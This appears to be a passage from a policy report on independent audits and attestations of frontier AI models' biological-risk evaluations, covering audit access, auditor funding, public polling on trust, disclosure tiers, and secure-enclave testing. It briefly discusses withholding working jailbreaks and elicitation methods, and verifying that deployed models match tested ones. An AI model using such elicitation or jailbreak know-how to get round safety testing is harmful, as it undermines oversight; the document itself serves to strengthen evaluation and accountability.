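Published work on biology by outside groups still appears to be at level 1, and SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models closely fit that level. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have some features of level 2 but did not cover biology. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI should come closer to level 2 than METR's reviews, but also on a subject other than biology. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor will have level 2 access to many documents but will not be required to test a model.

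Anthropic's filter failure shows why the level matters. A level 1 audit of Claude as customers used it would have missed the failure, and a level 2 audit would have caught it only if it sampled the contractors' platforms. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of checking a company's most visible system and treating it as typical of the rest.

### Who should pay

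The Illinois Act and the accord both let companies choose their auditors, and an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. In a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards another way of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

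Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audits only leading AI developers could not easily stay below that level, because there are too few of them. If it audited all six signatories of the accord and had no other clients, it would get an average of 17% of its income from each.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate each contribution at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Even a $10 million contribution would pay for about ten level 2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' price. Under the Illinois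 Act, a developer "may" pay its auditor, so the Act seems to allow a company to retain an auditor chosen and paid by a fund.

The fund would make an assessor's next contract depend less on giving a company a good report, but companies could still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the companies' Frontier Model Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. Contributions would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying after a bad report. The fund also couldn't make a company open its records to the assessor the fund had chosen. That would take a law or a binding contract.

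In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai raises a related problem with the accord by asking who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. It would set standards with government approval and could bar bad auditors. Neither the Illinois law nor the accord provides for such a body.

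### Shortages, secrets and speed

Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them own shares in an AI company that they cannot easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other specialists help if they disclosed their holdings. They also suggest that lead auditors hire subcontractors for subjects such as biological weapons. A large accounting firm could then bring in a few virologists. MultiState notes that the 2028 start date in Illinois leaves about a year and a half to train people. That may be enough time to teach auditors how AI companies work, but not to train many new virologists.

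Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or hazardous biological information. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small team reads a rival's confidential papers in a closed room and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Software may eventually help. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that lets each side protect its material during an evaluation, but only on small models not in commercial use. For biology, a closed room is probably better for now. Strict rules could also shield the company from scrutiny, because an auditor who is not allowed to take notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company later disputes.

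Keeping audits current is a harder problem. Krywko warned in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but not biology tests, because developers release new models every few months. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and filter settings, and withdraw it when those changed. This is sensible, but a favourable finding could then expire within weeks.

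Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies the Illinois rule covers, because a $1 million audit would take at most 0.2% of each company's revenue. But the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and $3 million for each later one, so a company that badly wanted to keep auditors out could afford the fines.

Audits at these prices would also produce little new evidence on uplift. A laboratory trial large enough to rule out a five-point rise in novices' success would require more than $1.7 million for participants' pay alone, at $20 an hour. Most auditors will therefore have to rely on trials that the company or someone else has already run.

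## Whom the public trusts to check

An audit of secret evidence can reassure people only if they believe the auditor. Since 2025, pollsters have asked Americans who should test AI models and whom they trust to judge them. Independent experts usually come first, the government second and the companies last. No published survey appears to have asked whether people would believe an attestation about secret biological evidence, so their likely reaction has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

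### Experts, government or companies

In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition between countries, asked the most direct question about who should check AI systems. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% of American adults thought independent experts should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, while 48% thought the government should and 37% thought each company should. The figures total 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) dates the interviews to 25 April to 5 May 2025.

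Vigers and Lall did not break that answer down by party. On a related question, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Gallup ran another survey for the project in June 2026, with 3,152 adults. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), reports that trust in AI was still low and largely unchanged, but does not update the figures on who should test it.

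Anthropic (2026) published a survey that asked about trust in experts, which is different from wanting them to run the tests. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over for the survey in November and December 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43% named independent experts, 20% the federal government and 15% AI companies. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it probably didn't shape the question to flatter itself, since it published a result in which AI companies came last.

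A third survey, the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the polling company Verasight, left experts out. On 18 and 19 June, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the government's dispute with Anthropic over a new model. About a week earlier, the Commerce Department's order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Federal government | AI companies |
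|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions differ and only the first is about testing. The order is the same wherever pollsters offered the choice. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a slightly different order when it asked who should determine how such systems develop. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and the companies.

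Public trust in companies may be rising. In a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% said they had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. But the question covered any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so the result is weak evidence of trust in the firms that test models for biological risk.

The last row of the table comes closest of these surveys to the problem of secret evidence. The government had cited an undisclosed national security concern, and almost nobody who answered could have known whether it was justified. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. This was a sensible answer, and it suggests that an outside reviewer would have had a large undecided audience. The report's claim that Americans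 trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge safety is true only of those who picked a side.

### How wording changes the result

Large majorities support outside checks in principle. In the same survey, 89% of adults supported requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. But Verasight offered only degrees of support and opposition, so people with no view had to pick a side, and it gave no arguments against the idea.

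The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, got lower figures when it included objections and a "not sure" option. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. According to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question described tests by government experts for risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, then said that critics feared too much government influence and slower American development. Support was 59%, with 23% opposed. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

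The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* claims that Americans back the White House's move towards safety procedures by 20 to one. The AI Policy Institute's figures show support for government testing at about 2.6 to one. Both organisations wanted to show support for testing, so the difference probably comes more from their questions than from their politics. A politician who quoted only one ratio could make the public look either nearly unanimous or fairly divided.

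The AI Policy Institute also asked voters about CAISI by name, telling them that it evaluated AI for threats including bioweapons, that it existed only by executive action, and that a future administration could weaken or abolish it. After hearing arguments from both sides, 64% supported establishing it in law, 17% opposed this and 20% were unsure. Support was nearly the same among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%).

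This is evidence that a permanent testing body would be popular, but it doesn't show that people trust CAISI's findings. The institute had to explain what CAISI was before asking, and people can want a public body to exist without believing everything it publishes. They may also want the government to act while doubting that it will act well. Steven Kull, director of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, drew a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, saying the public was wary of government regulation of AI but more wary of leaving AI unconstrained.

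### Trust that moves with the presidency

The Pew Research Center has asked the same questions about AI under two presidents. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% in 2024. Views within each party changed much more, in opposite directions. The party figures for AI in the table below come from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and the figures for scientists come from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. Pew counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

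| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 (Biden) | Republicans, latest (Trump) | Democrats, 2024 (Biden) | Democrats, latest (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| Scientists to act in the public's best interests | 34% | 34% | 12% | 10% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government on AI. By 2026, they were 13 points less likely. Most of this 29-point swing came from Democrats losing confidence. Even under their preferred president, most members of each party had little or no confidence in the government on AI.

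The reversal happened quickly. The Next Web (2026) reports that in another Pew survey, in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. President Trump had been in office for about two months, and the Commerce Department had not yet renamed its testing unit. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so they can't be combined into a trend, but people seem to have responded mainly to who was in charge rather than to the unit's test reports.

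Pew also conducted its 2026 survey before the White House removed CAISI's director and reportedly told the unit to stop publishing its assessments, so neither event can explain the Democrats' loss of confidence, though both could have deepened it since. In September 2026, CBS News reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that AI was used appropriately.

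The AI Policy Institute's survey also found more support among Republicans than Democrats for testing itself, with 65% and 56% respectively in favour of tests by government experts. This gap is less certain, because a nine-point difference could be due to chance. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, but with roughly 350 people in each party, the margin would be about seven points for each party and about ten for the difference between them.

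Republicans and Democrats would each probably be more likely to doubt an attestation signed only by a federal unit when the other party held the presidency. If the Commerce Department's testing unit certified a company's safeguards shortly before the presidency changed parties, many of the people inclined to believe the attestation would doubt it a few months later, while it was still in use, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the work. A permanent legal basis would protect the unit from abolition but wouldn't necessarily prevent these shifts in trust, because the government that people distrust would still be running it.

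Public confidence in scientists barely moved when the presidency changed hands. In October 2025, 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 76% a year earlier. Kennedy and Kikuchi also asked whether the United States was losing ground to other countries in science. The share of Democrats who thought so rose from 37% in 2023 to 65% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 44% to 32%. Who governs the country apparently affects how people judge its scientific performance, but not how they judge scientists.

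Scientists are a steadier choice than a federal agency to vouch for secret evidence, but Democrats trust them more than Republicans do. In an October 2025 Pew survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Only 13% of Republicans had a great deal, compared with 44% of Democrats. The gap opened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, and that share has not recovered. The public may trust biologists who review AI evidence less than these figures suggest, because their field was at the centre of disputes over the pandemic, but Pew asked only about scientists in general.

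*The surprising truth about trust in science* cites the General Social Survey, in which more than 80% of Americans have expressed at least some confidence in the scientific community throughout the past 50 years. But the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in institutions.

The choice of institution may also matter. When asked who contributes at least quite a bit to American science, Democrats most often named colleges and universities (71%), while Republicans most often named private companies (56%). Democrats might therefore trust a panel made up only of professors more than Republicans would. This is a guess, because people may believe a group contributes to science without trusting it to be honest. None of these surveys measured trust in the National Academies, and all the respondents were American, so the results don't show how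 much people in Britain trust UK AISI.

### Honesty, motives and messengers

People seem to doubt experts' character more than their ability. In a Pew survey described in Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), nearly 90% of Americans called scientists intelligent but only 65% called them honest. If people see reviewers of AI evidence the same way, a panel would gain more credibility by stating who paid it and who could edit its report than by adding another eminent virologist.

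The same survey found that 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates. Overall, 48% wanted scientists to establish the facts and stay out of policy. A reviewer who confirms that a company's summary matches its records stays within that role, but would go beyond it by adding that the government should ban the model. The recommendation might be right, but it gives readers who dislike it a new reason to doubt the finding. Putting the finding and the recommendation in separate documents would take little effort.

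Companies face even more suspicion about their motives. In a Verasight survey, 43% of adults thought the regulations AI companies have proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A company that announces a favourable review of its own evidence can expect some of the same suspicion, even if the reviewer was free to criticise.

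Verasight also tested how much the messenger affects support for a message, though with a policy proposal rather than an expert finding. It described a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the rest read only that "a Senator" had. Naming Sanders, who is on the left, reduced support from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans.

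With about 845 people in each half, the overall drop of five points could be due to chance. The 11-point drop among Republicans is only slightly more persuasive. If each half included about 300 Republicans, which seems likely, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points. This drop is unsurprising, and it suggests that one prominent partisan among the signatories could considerably reduce support for an attestation on the other side. Verasight did not test whether including a prominent partisan from each side would win that support back.

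These surveys also do not show whether a reviewer gains or loses credibility by admitting uncertainty, disclosing a payment or publishing a dissent. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by writing a short attestation about a secret biology test and randomly varying who signed it, who paid and whether the signatories disagreed. With 1,000 people reading each version, the pollster would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six percentage points in the share who believed it. Detecting differences of that size within each party would require about 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans per version.

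### Being trusted and deserving it

Such statements clearly have an audience. Verasight found that 48% of adults were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, and another 39% were somewhat concerned. Among people aged 65 and over, 59% were very concerned, compared with 34% of those under 30. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), commissioned by an advocacy group, reports that 63% believed AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave biological weapons and the blackmail of users as examples, which probably raised the figure.

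Polls measure whether people trust a reviewer, but they don't show whether the reviewer deserves that trust. A reviewer deserves trust if it has seen the relevant records, understands them and can publish unfavorable findings. Hardly anyone answering a survey knows whether a reviewer meets those conditions. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing staff answer as reassuring, which is good evidence that METR checks carefully, but few of the people who told Gallup they wanted independent experts are likely to have heard of METR.

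The popularity of "independent experts" also gives companies a reason to hire evaluators they can call independent. Vigers and Lall report no definition of the term. Respondents who chose it may have imagined a university scientist with no ties to the industry, but a company could use it for a firm that it selected and paid, and whose report it had the right to approve. OpenAI's published contract terms fit that description, at least for some of its testers. The 72% who wanted independent experts may not have wanted that arrangement, and the figure might be much lower if a pollster described it to them first.

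Most supporters of the party out of power might disbelieve a government laboratory's biology test even if it were the most thorough in the country. Hiring a more popular reviewer who had seen less of the evidence would raise trust in polls but leave the public worse informed. It would be better to have the laboratory do the test and scientists whom both parties respect examine its records.

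## How to write an informative statement about evidence that stays secret

Outside experts have examined secret or unpublished evidence on very different terms. The table compares eight cases.

| Case | Who chose the outsider | Who paid | What the outsider saw | Who controlled publication | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI on Sonnet and o1 | Governments, with the companies' consent | Governments | Unreleased models, for a limited time | The institutes; companies' rights unknown | American biology results in words and charts, no British ones |
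| Los Alamos on o1 | The laboratory and OpenAI | The laboratory | Its own trial of ten novices | The laboratory; OpenAI's rights unknown | Every participant's outcome |
| Relman on an unnamed chatbot | The company | The company | An unreleased chatbot | The company, through a confidentiality agreement | A general description |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not stated in the summary | A version without safeguards | SecureBio by its principles, OpenAI by its standard contract | Scores on several tests |
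| METR on Anthropic's risk reports (not biology) | Anthropic | No fee reported | Unpublished material and written answers | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Specific errors and disagreements |
| National Research Council on the anthrax letters | The National Academies, at the FBI's request | The FBI | About 9,600 pages, none classified | The Academies | A finding beside each official claim |
| NSABB on the H5N1 papers | The US government | The US government | Full manuscripts and a classified briefing | The board, with its discussions confidential | The vote and both sides' reasons |
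| PCLOB on telephone records | The president and Senate | The US government | Classified files and briefings | The board, after a classification review | Findings on 12 cases |

How much the public learns depends a lot on what the reviewer decides to write down. Neither payment nor formal control explains the difference here. METR described specific errors although Anthropic could have blocked its review, while UK AISI, a public body, released no biology results for either model.

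### Details that help readers and details that help attackers

Readers need detail to judge a statement about secret evidence, but some details, such as a usable protocol or a working jailbreak, would also help an attacker. Publishing other details would spoil a test, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping questions or answers private.

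Most of the information a sceptical reader needs carries none of these dangers. For example, a statistician wants to know how many novices took part in a trial, and that number doesn't help an attacker. The hard cases are fewer, and include the name of a model with a serious weakness, scores on narrow topics, and the methods testers used to draw out a model's full ability.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts such information by who should receive it. The public gets the research question, the general methods, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed methods, full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how) and detailed interpretation of results. Only the developer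 and others directly responsible for managing the risk get specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets.

For eight of the 18 items, the tier can change with the result. For example, if a test finds that a model has an exploitable weakness, the company might withhold the model's name. This may be sensible in a single case, but if companies name their models only when the results are good, readers will learn to assume that an unnamed model had bad results. The guidance is also unclear about models already on the market. One passage recommends naming them so that outside experts can help reduce the danger, and another recommends not publishing that a particular model has such a weakness.

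Some experts argue, according to the Frontier Model Forum, that companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator who has found nothing dangerous has less to keep secret, and outsiders need the detail to check the claim. This argument is good, and it applies to the attestations that companies most want. It is weaker if the evaluator found nothing only because of poor elicitation, since the published questions might then help someone else elicit the ability.

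The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. It proposes selective disclosure, with one version of the findings for the public, a fuller one for trusted bodies and a third for the developer. It advises withholding dangerous data, insights from attacks on a model, and test questions that later models might train on. It does not include commercial secrets in that list, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers protect proprietary material.

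The Canadian institute also warns evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the details they release. A report might omit a virus's name but describe the experiment so fully that any virologist could guess which virus was used.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency". The UK institute's own reports on Sonnet and o1, published well before the post, gave neither the purpose nor the method of its biology tests, both of which the Canadian institute treats as part of the minimum disclosure.

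### What can usually be published

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how companies should describe chemical and biological tests in the documents they publish with new models. It was written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A company's report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The score measures how well a company describes its tests, so a badly designed test can get full marks. The standard covers sets of test questions and offers only preliminary advice on trials with people. Some of its authors work for METR and SecureBio, which might provide the outside reviews it calls for.

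An attestation can safely begin with the question the test addressed and the threshold the company used, since publishing the threshold doesn't help an attacker. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the company tells an outside party in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score will lead to more tests.

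The reviewer should state the exact model version and which safeguards were on, since a model that refuses half the questions can seem less capable than it is. Readers also need to know which records the reviewer saw, who selected them and how long the review lasted.

Sample sizes, overall scores and margins of error are almost always safe to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. A company that publishes only the 83% score hides this uncertainty without protecting anyone.

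Disagreement is usually safe to publish too. In another of STREAM's examples, three of the eight people on a safety team object to the company's risk rating. The company summarises each person's reasons, reports that an outside panel split two to one, and describes the extra precautions its leaders then took, without revealing anything that would help someone make a weapon.

Each redaction should come with its own reason, so that readers can see whether it protects the public or the company. The reviewer can also say whether the reason is fair and, as SecureBio already promises to do, whether the missing text affects the conclusion.

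Some material has to stay secret, but a reviewer can usually publish something in its place.

| Usually withheld | Reason | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A hazardous question and its answer | It could teach the method | The text without the pathogen, genes and steps, and how hard the question is compared with the others |
| A private question set | Later models could train on it | The number of questions, who wrote and checked them, and one example |
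| A working jailbreak | Others could use it | How often it worked, how long it took to find and whether the developer has fixed it |
| Detailed elicitation methods | Attackers could copy them | The hours spent, the general approach and an outsider's opinion of the effort |
| A full threat model | It could serve as a plan | The attacker's assumed skills, budget and general aim |
| Transcripts of a trial | They may contain usable advice | The number of sessions, how many the reviewer read and how the reviewer chose them |

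The fourth row is the most disputed. STREAM asks companies to describe their elicitation in detail. The Frontier Model Forum would generally limit even an outline to trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want it public.

STREAM does not penalise a company for omitting sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, that provides an attestation for the company's report. This is a reasonable compromise, but McCaslin and colleagues ask only that the attestation be relevant to the missing details, so a vague one might be enough. One of their examples of excellent reporting has this weakness, because the company reports that six government experts confirmed its risk rating but does not name them or say whether they could have disagreed in public.

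### What three company reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports that spring, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object.

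Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully satisfied eight, at least one partly satisfied another eight, and none satisfied the remaining seven, even partly. Each report satisfied fewer criteria for any single test. For its best-described test, the o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report no more than five of 19.

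No report included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The danger of publishing such details might partly explain the first two omissions, but it doesn't explain the third well, because stating a threshold reveals no biological information.

Details that are safe to publish, such as a test's format, can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was not concealment. But a reviewer who confirmed only that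 both models had scored 59% would have misled readers with a true statement.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, others had already published the experts' scores, so the danger of disclosing them cannot explain why Google left them out.

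These findings may not apply to more recent reports. The researchers chose three of the more detailed reports then available, and they had the impression that reporting had improved over time.

### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives serious uplift, and then sees an outside expert's endorsement. The reader should revise that estimate based on how likely the expert was to issue the endorsement if the model does give serious uplift, compared with how likely if it does not.

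A vague endorsement is easy to sign. Say the expert would issue one with probability 0.9 if there is no serious uplift and 0.6 if there is. The reader's new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 ÷ 0.84, or about 14%.

A specific statement from a reviewer who is free to dissent is harder to sign if the model is dangerous, because the reviewer would have to lie, make a mistake or be deceived. If the probabilities are 0.8 without serious uplift and 0.1 with it, the new estimate is

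(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.66, or about 3%.

The specific statement is more informative, even though the reviewer is less likely to issue it when the model is harmless (a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9). A careful reviewer will sometimes refuse to sign for a harmless model because the evidence is too weak, and companies may not like that.

A detailed statement lowers the estimate less if the reader suspects that the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. The 0.1 might then become 0.4, and the estimate would fall only to 11%. The statement should therefore include the reviewer's terms along with the results.

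### A weak attestation and a strong one

Imagine that a company called Alder Labs is about to release a model called Alder 3. A weak attestation might read:

> We are independent experts in biosecurity. Alder Labs gave us extensive access to its testing of Alder 3. We found its methods rigorous and agree that the model gives no meaningful uplift. For security reasons, we cannot share details.

"Extensive access" could mean an afternoon of viewing slides, and readers can't tell from "independent" who paid. Without a threshold for "meaningful", it would be hard to use any later discovery to show that the experts were wrong.

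A strong attestation for the same model might read:

> Alder Labs claims that Alder 3 raises the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task by less than five percentage points. Two virologists, a statistician and a specialist in testing AI models reviewed the evidence. Three of us agree with the claim. One of the virologists disagrees because she considers five points too large a margin for this task. The company registered the margin with a university before the trial. It randomly assigned 300 novices to use the model with its safeguards off and 300 to use only the internet. Twenty succeeded with the model and 19 without it, a difference of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +4. Success could still be up to 1.9 times as likely with the model. We spent 15 days with the records, recalculated the results and read 80 randomly chosen sessions. We could not confirm that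 the company had shown us every trial it ran. The company removed the name of the virus and the procedure as hazardous, and the name of a supplier as confidential. We think removing the supplier's name was unnecessary, but it does not affect our conclusion. Alder Labs chose us and paid each of us a fixed fee in advance. It could ask us to remove hazardous or confidential details, but could not change our conclusions or stop publication. Our finding covers version 3.0 and novices working alone. It does not cover experts, groups, the purchase of materials or retrained versions. We will publicly withdraw our finding if we learn that the evidence was wrong.

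This statement names no pathogen or method, but it still gives readers plenty to criticise. They can side with the dissenting virologist, worry about the 1.9 figure, or ask Alder Labs whether it ran other trials. The reviewers could also state the AI Assurance Level of their work.

The strong attestation also makes a narrower claim than the weak one. It should hardly change the mind of a reader who worries mainly about trained biologists, because the trial could easily have had the same result even if the model helped experts a great deal. For that reader, the 0.1 in the calculation would be far too low.

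Few companies will pay for a trial with 600 people, so most honest attestations will have to report weaker evidence. A company would rather say "no meaningful uplift" than "the trial was too small to rule out a doubling", but the second statement gives the public more information.

### Promises made before anyone knows the results

A company can make an attestation more convincing by promising, before the review begins, to publish the outcome. Without such a promise, it could hire three reviewers privately and release whichever statement was favourable. If the reviewers worked independently and the probabilities given above for the specific statement applied to each of them, a reader who knew about this practice should lower the 20% only to about 6%, instead of 3%.

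A public promise also makes silence informative. If the reader knows that a review took place and no favourable statement appears, the estimate rises from 20% to 53% under the same probabilities. METR was allowed to announce that it was reviewing Anthropic's February report, which had some of this effect.

Publishing an unfavourable result may be hazardous, because announcing a dangerous weakness in a model already on sale may attract people who want to exploit it. A company could promise to publish a minimum statement by a set date that leaves time to fix the problem first. The statement would cover the model, the question, the threshold and whether the model passed. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers would let a company withhold even some of this after a bad result.

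A company could also keep such a promise and still avoid unfavorable results by ordering reviews only of models it expects to pass or by choosing a lenient threshold. In one STREAM example, the company registers five warning signs with the British and American institutes and will raise the model's risk rating if at least three appear. One sign is a 30-percentage-point increase in novices' success. Early registration shows that the company did not move this threshold afterwards, but not that 30 points is a sensible choice. Registration also doesn't commit the company to publishing, and STREAM lets a company change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

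Reviewers need a way to show that a review has gone wrong, even if they cannot reveal why. The company and the reviewer could announce the start of the review and agree that the reviewer may publicly withdraw at any time. In METR's project with four AI companies, by contrast, a company could leave without an announcement.

A withdrawal without a stated reason is hard to interpret. The reviewer might have found something alarming, lost access, run out of money or fallen ill, and the press would probably assume the worst. To make the reason clearer, the reviewer could choose from a short list agreed in advance, such as "the company refused access" or "we could not agree on redactions". Even then, a small reviewing firm that depends on repeat business may finish a bland report rather than withdraw. Companies may also reject the withdrawal clause, because a reviewer could threaten to withdraw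 to win an argument.

### More reviewers and later release

If two reviewers each signed the specific statement, and their judgements were completely independent, the reader's estimate would fall to about 0.4%. In practice the second signature lowers the estimate much less, because both reviewers usually see the same records. If half of the 0.1 chance of a wrong signature came from faulty records that would mislead any reviewer, two signatures would lower the estimate only to about 2%, compared with 3% for one.

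A second reviewer helps most when they gather different evidence or have different skills. A statistician may notice a badly chosen sample that a virologist misses. Reviewers should write down their opinions before they talk to each other, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway the others before they record their disagreement. However, each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak, and experts are scarce.

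Releasing the evidence after a delay lets the public check an attestation later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. Reviewers who know that others will eventually read the evidence have more reason to be careful. The reviewer can immediately publish a hash of the sealed report to prove later that nobody has altered it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

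Releasing evidence late works better for jailbreaks than for biology. A company can block a jailbreak (unless people have already downloaded the model), but a protocol for making a virus will still work in a year. Even when late release is safe, it comes after the public has had to decide whether to trust the model. The release date should be fixed in advance, because otherwise the company can keep postponing it.

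### Tests that hide the model and the questions

An evaluator may not want to give a developer its secret questions, and the developer will not want to hand over its model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside tests need to protect both sides' privacy. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since SecureBio and the government institutes have produced useful results under ordinary agreements. But technical safeguards for that privacy could help where the two sides do not trust each other.

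Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype using a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The test runs in several steps:

1. The enclave proves to both sides which software it is running.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and scoring program.
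3. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes this record in a public log.
5. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one in the record.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of pre-deployment tests, which is that the company may release a different version of the model from the one it submitted. The signed record does not show that the test questions were good. In biology, a reviewer would still have to explain what the score means.

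The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 about 100 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor runs the same model. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much, but the prices in their table imply about 48 times. They expect suitable graphics processors to reduce this to about five times.

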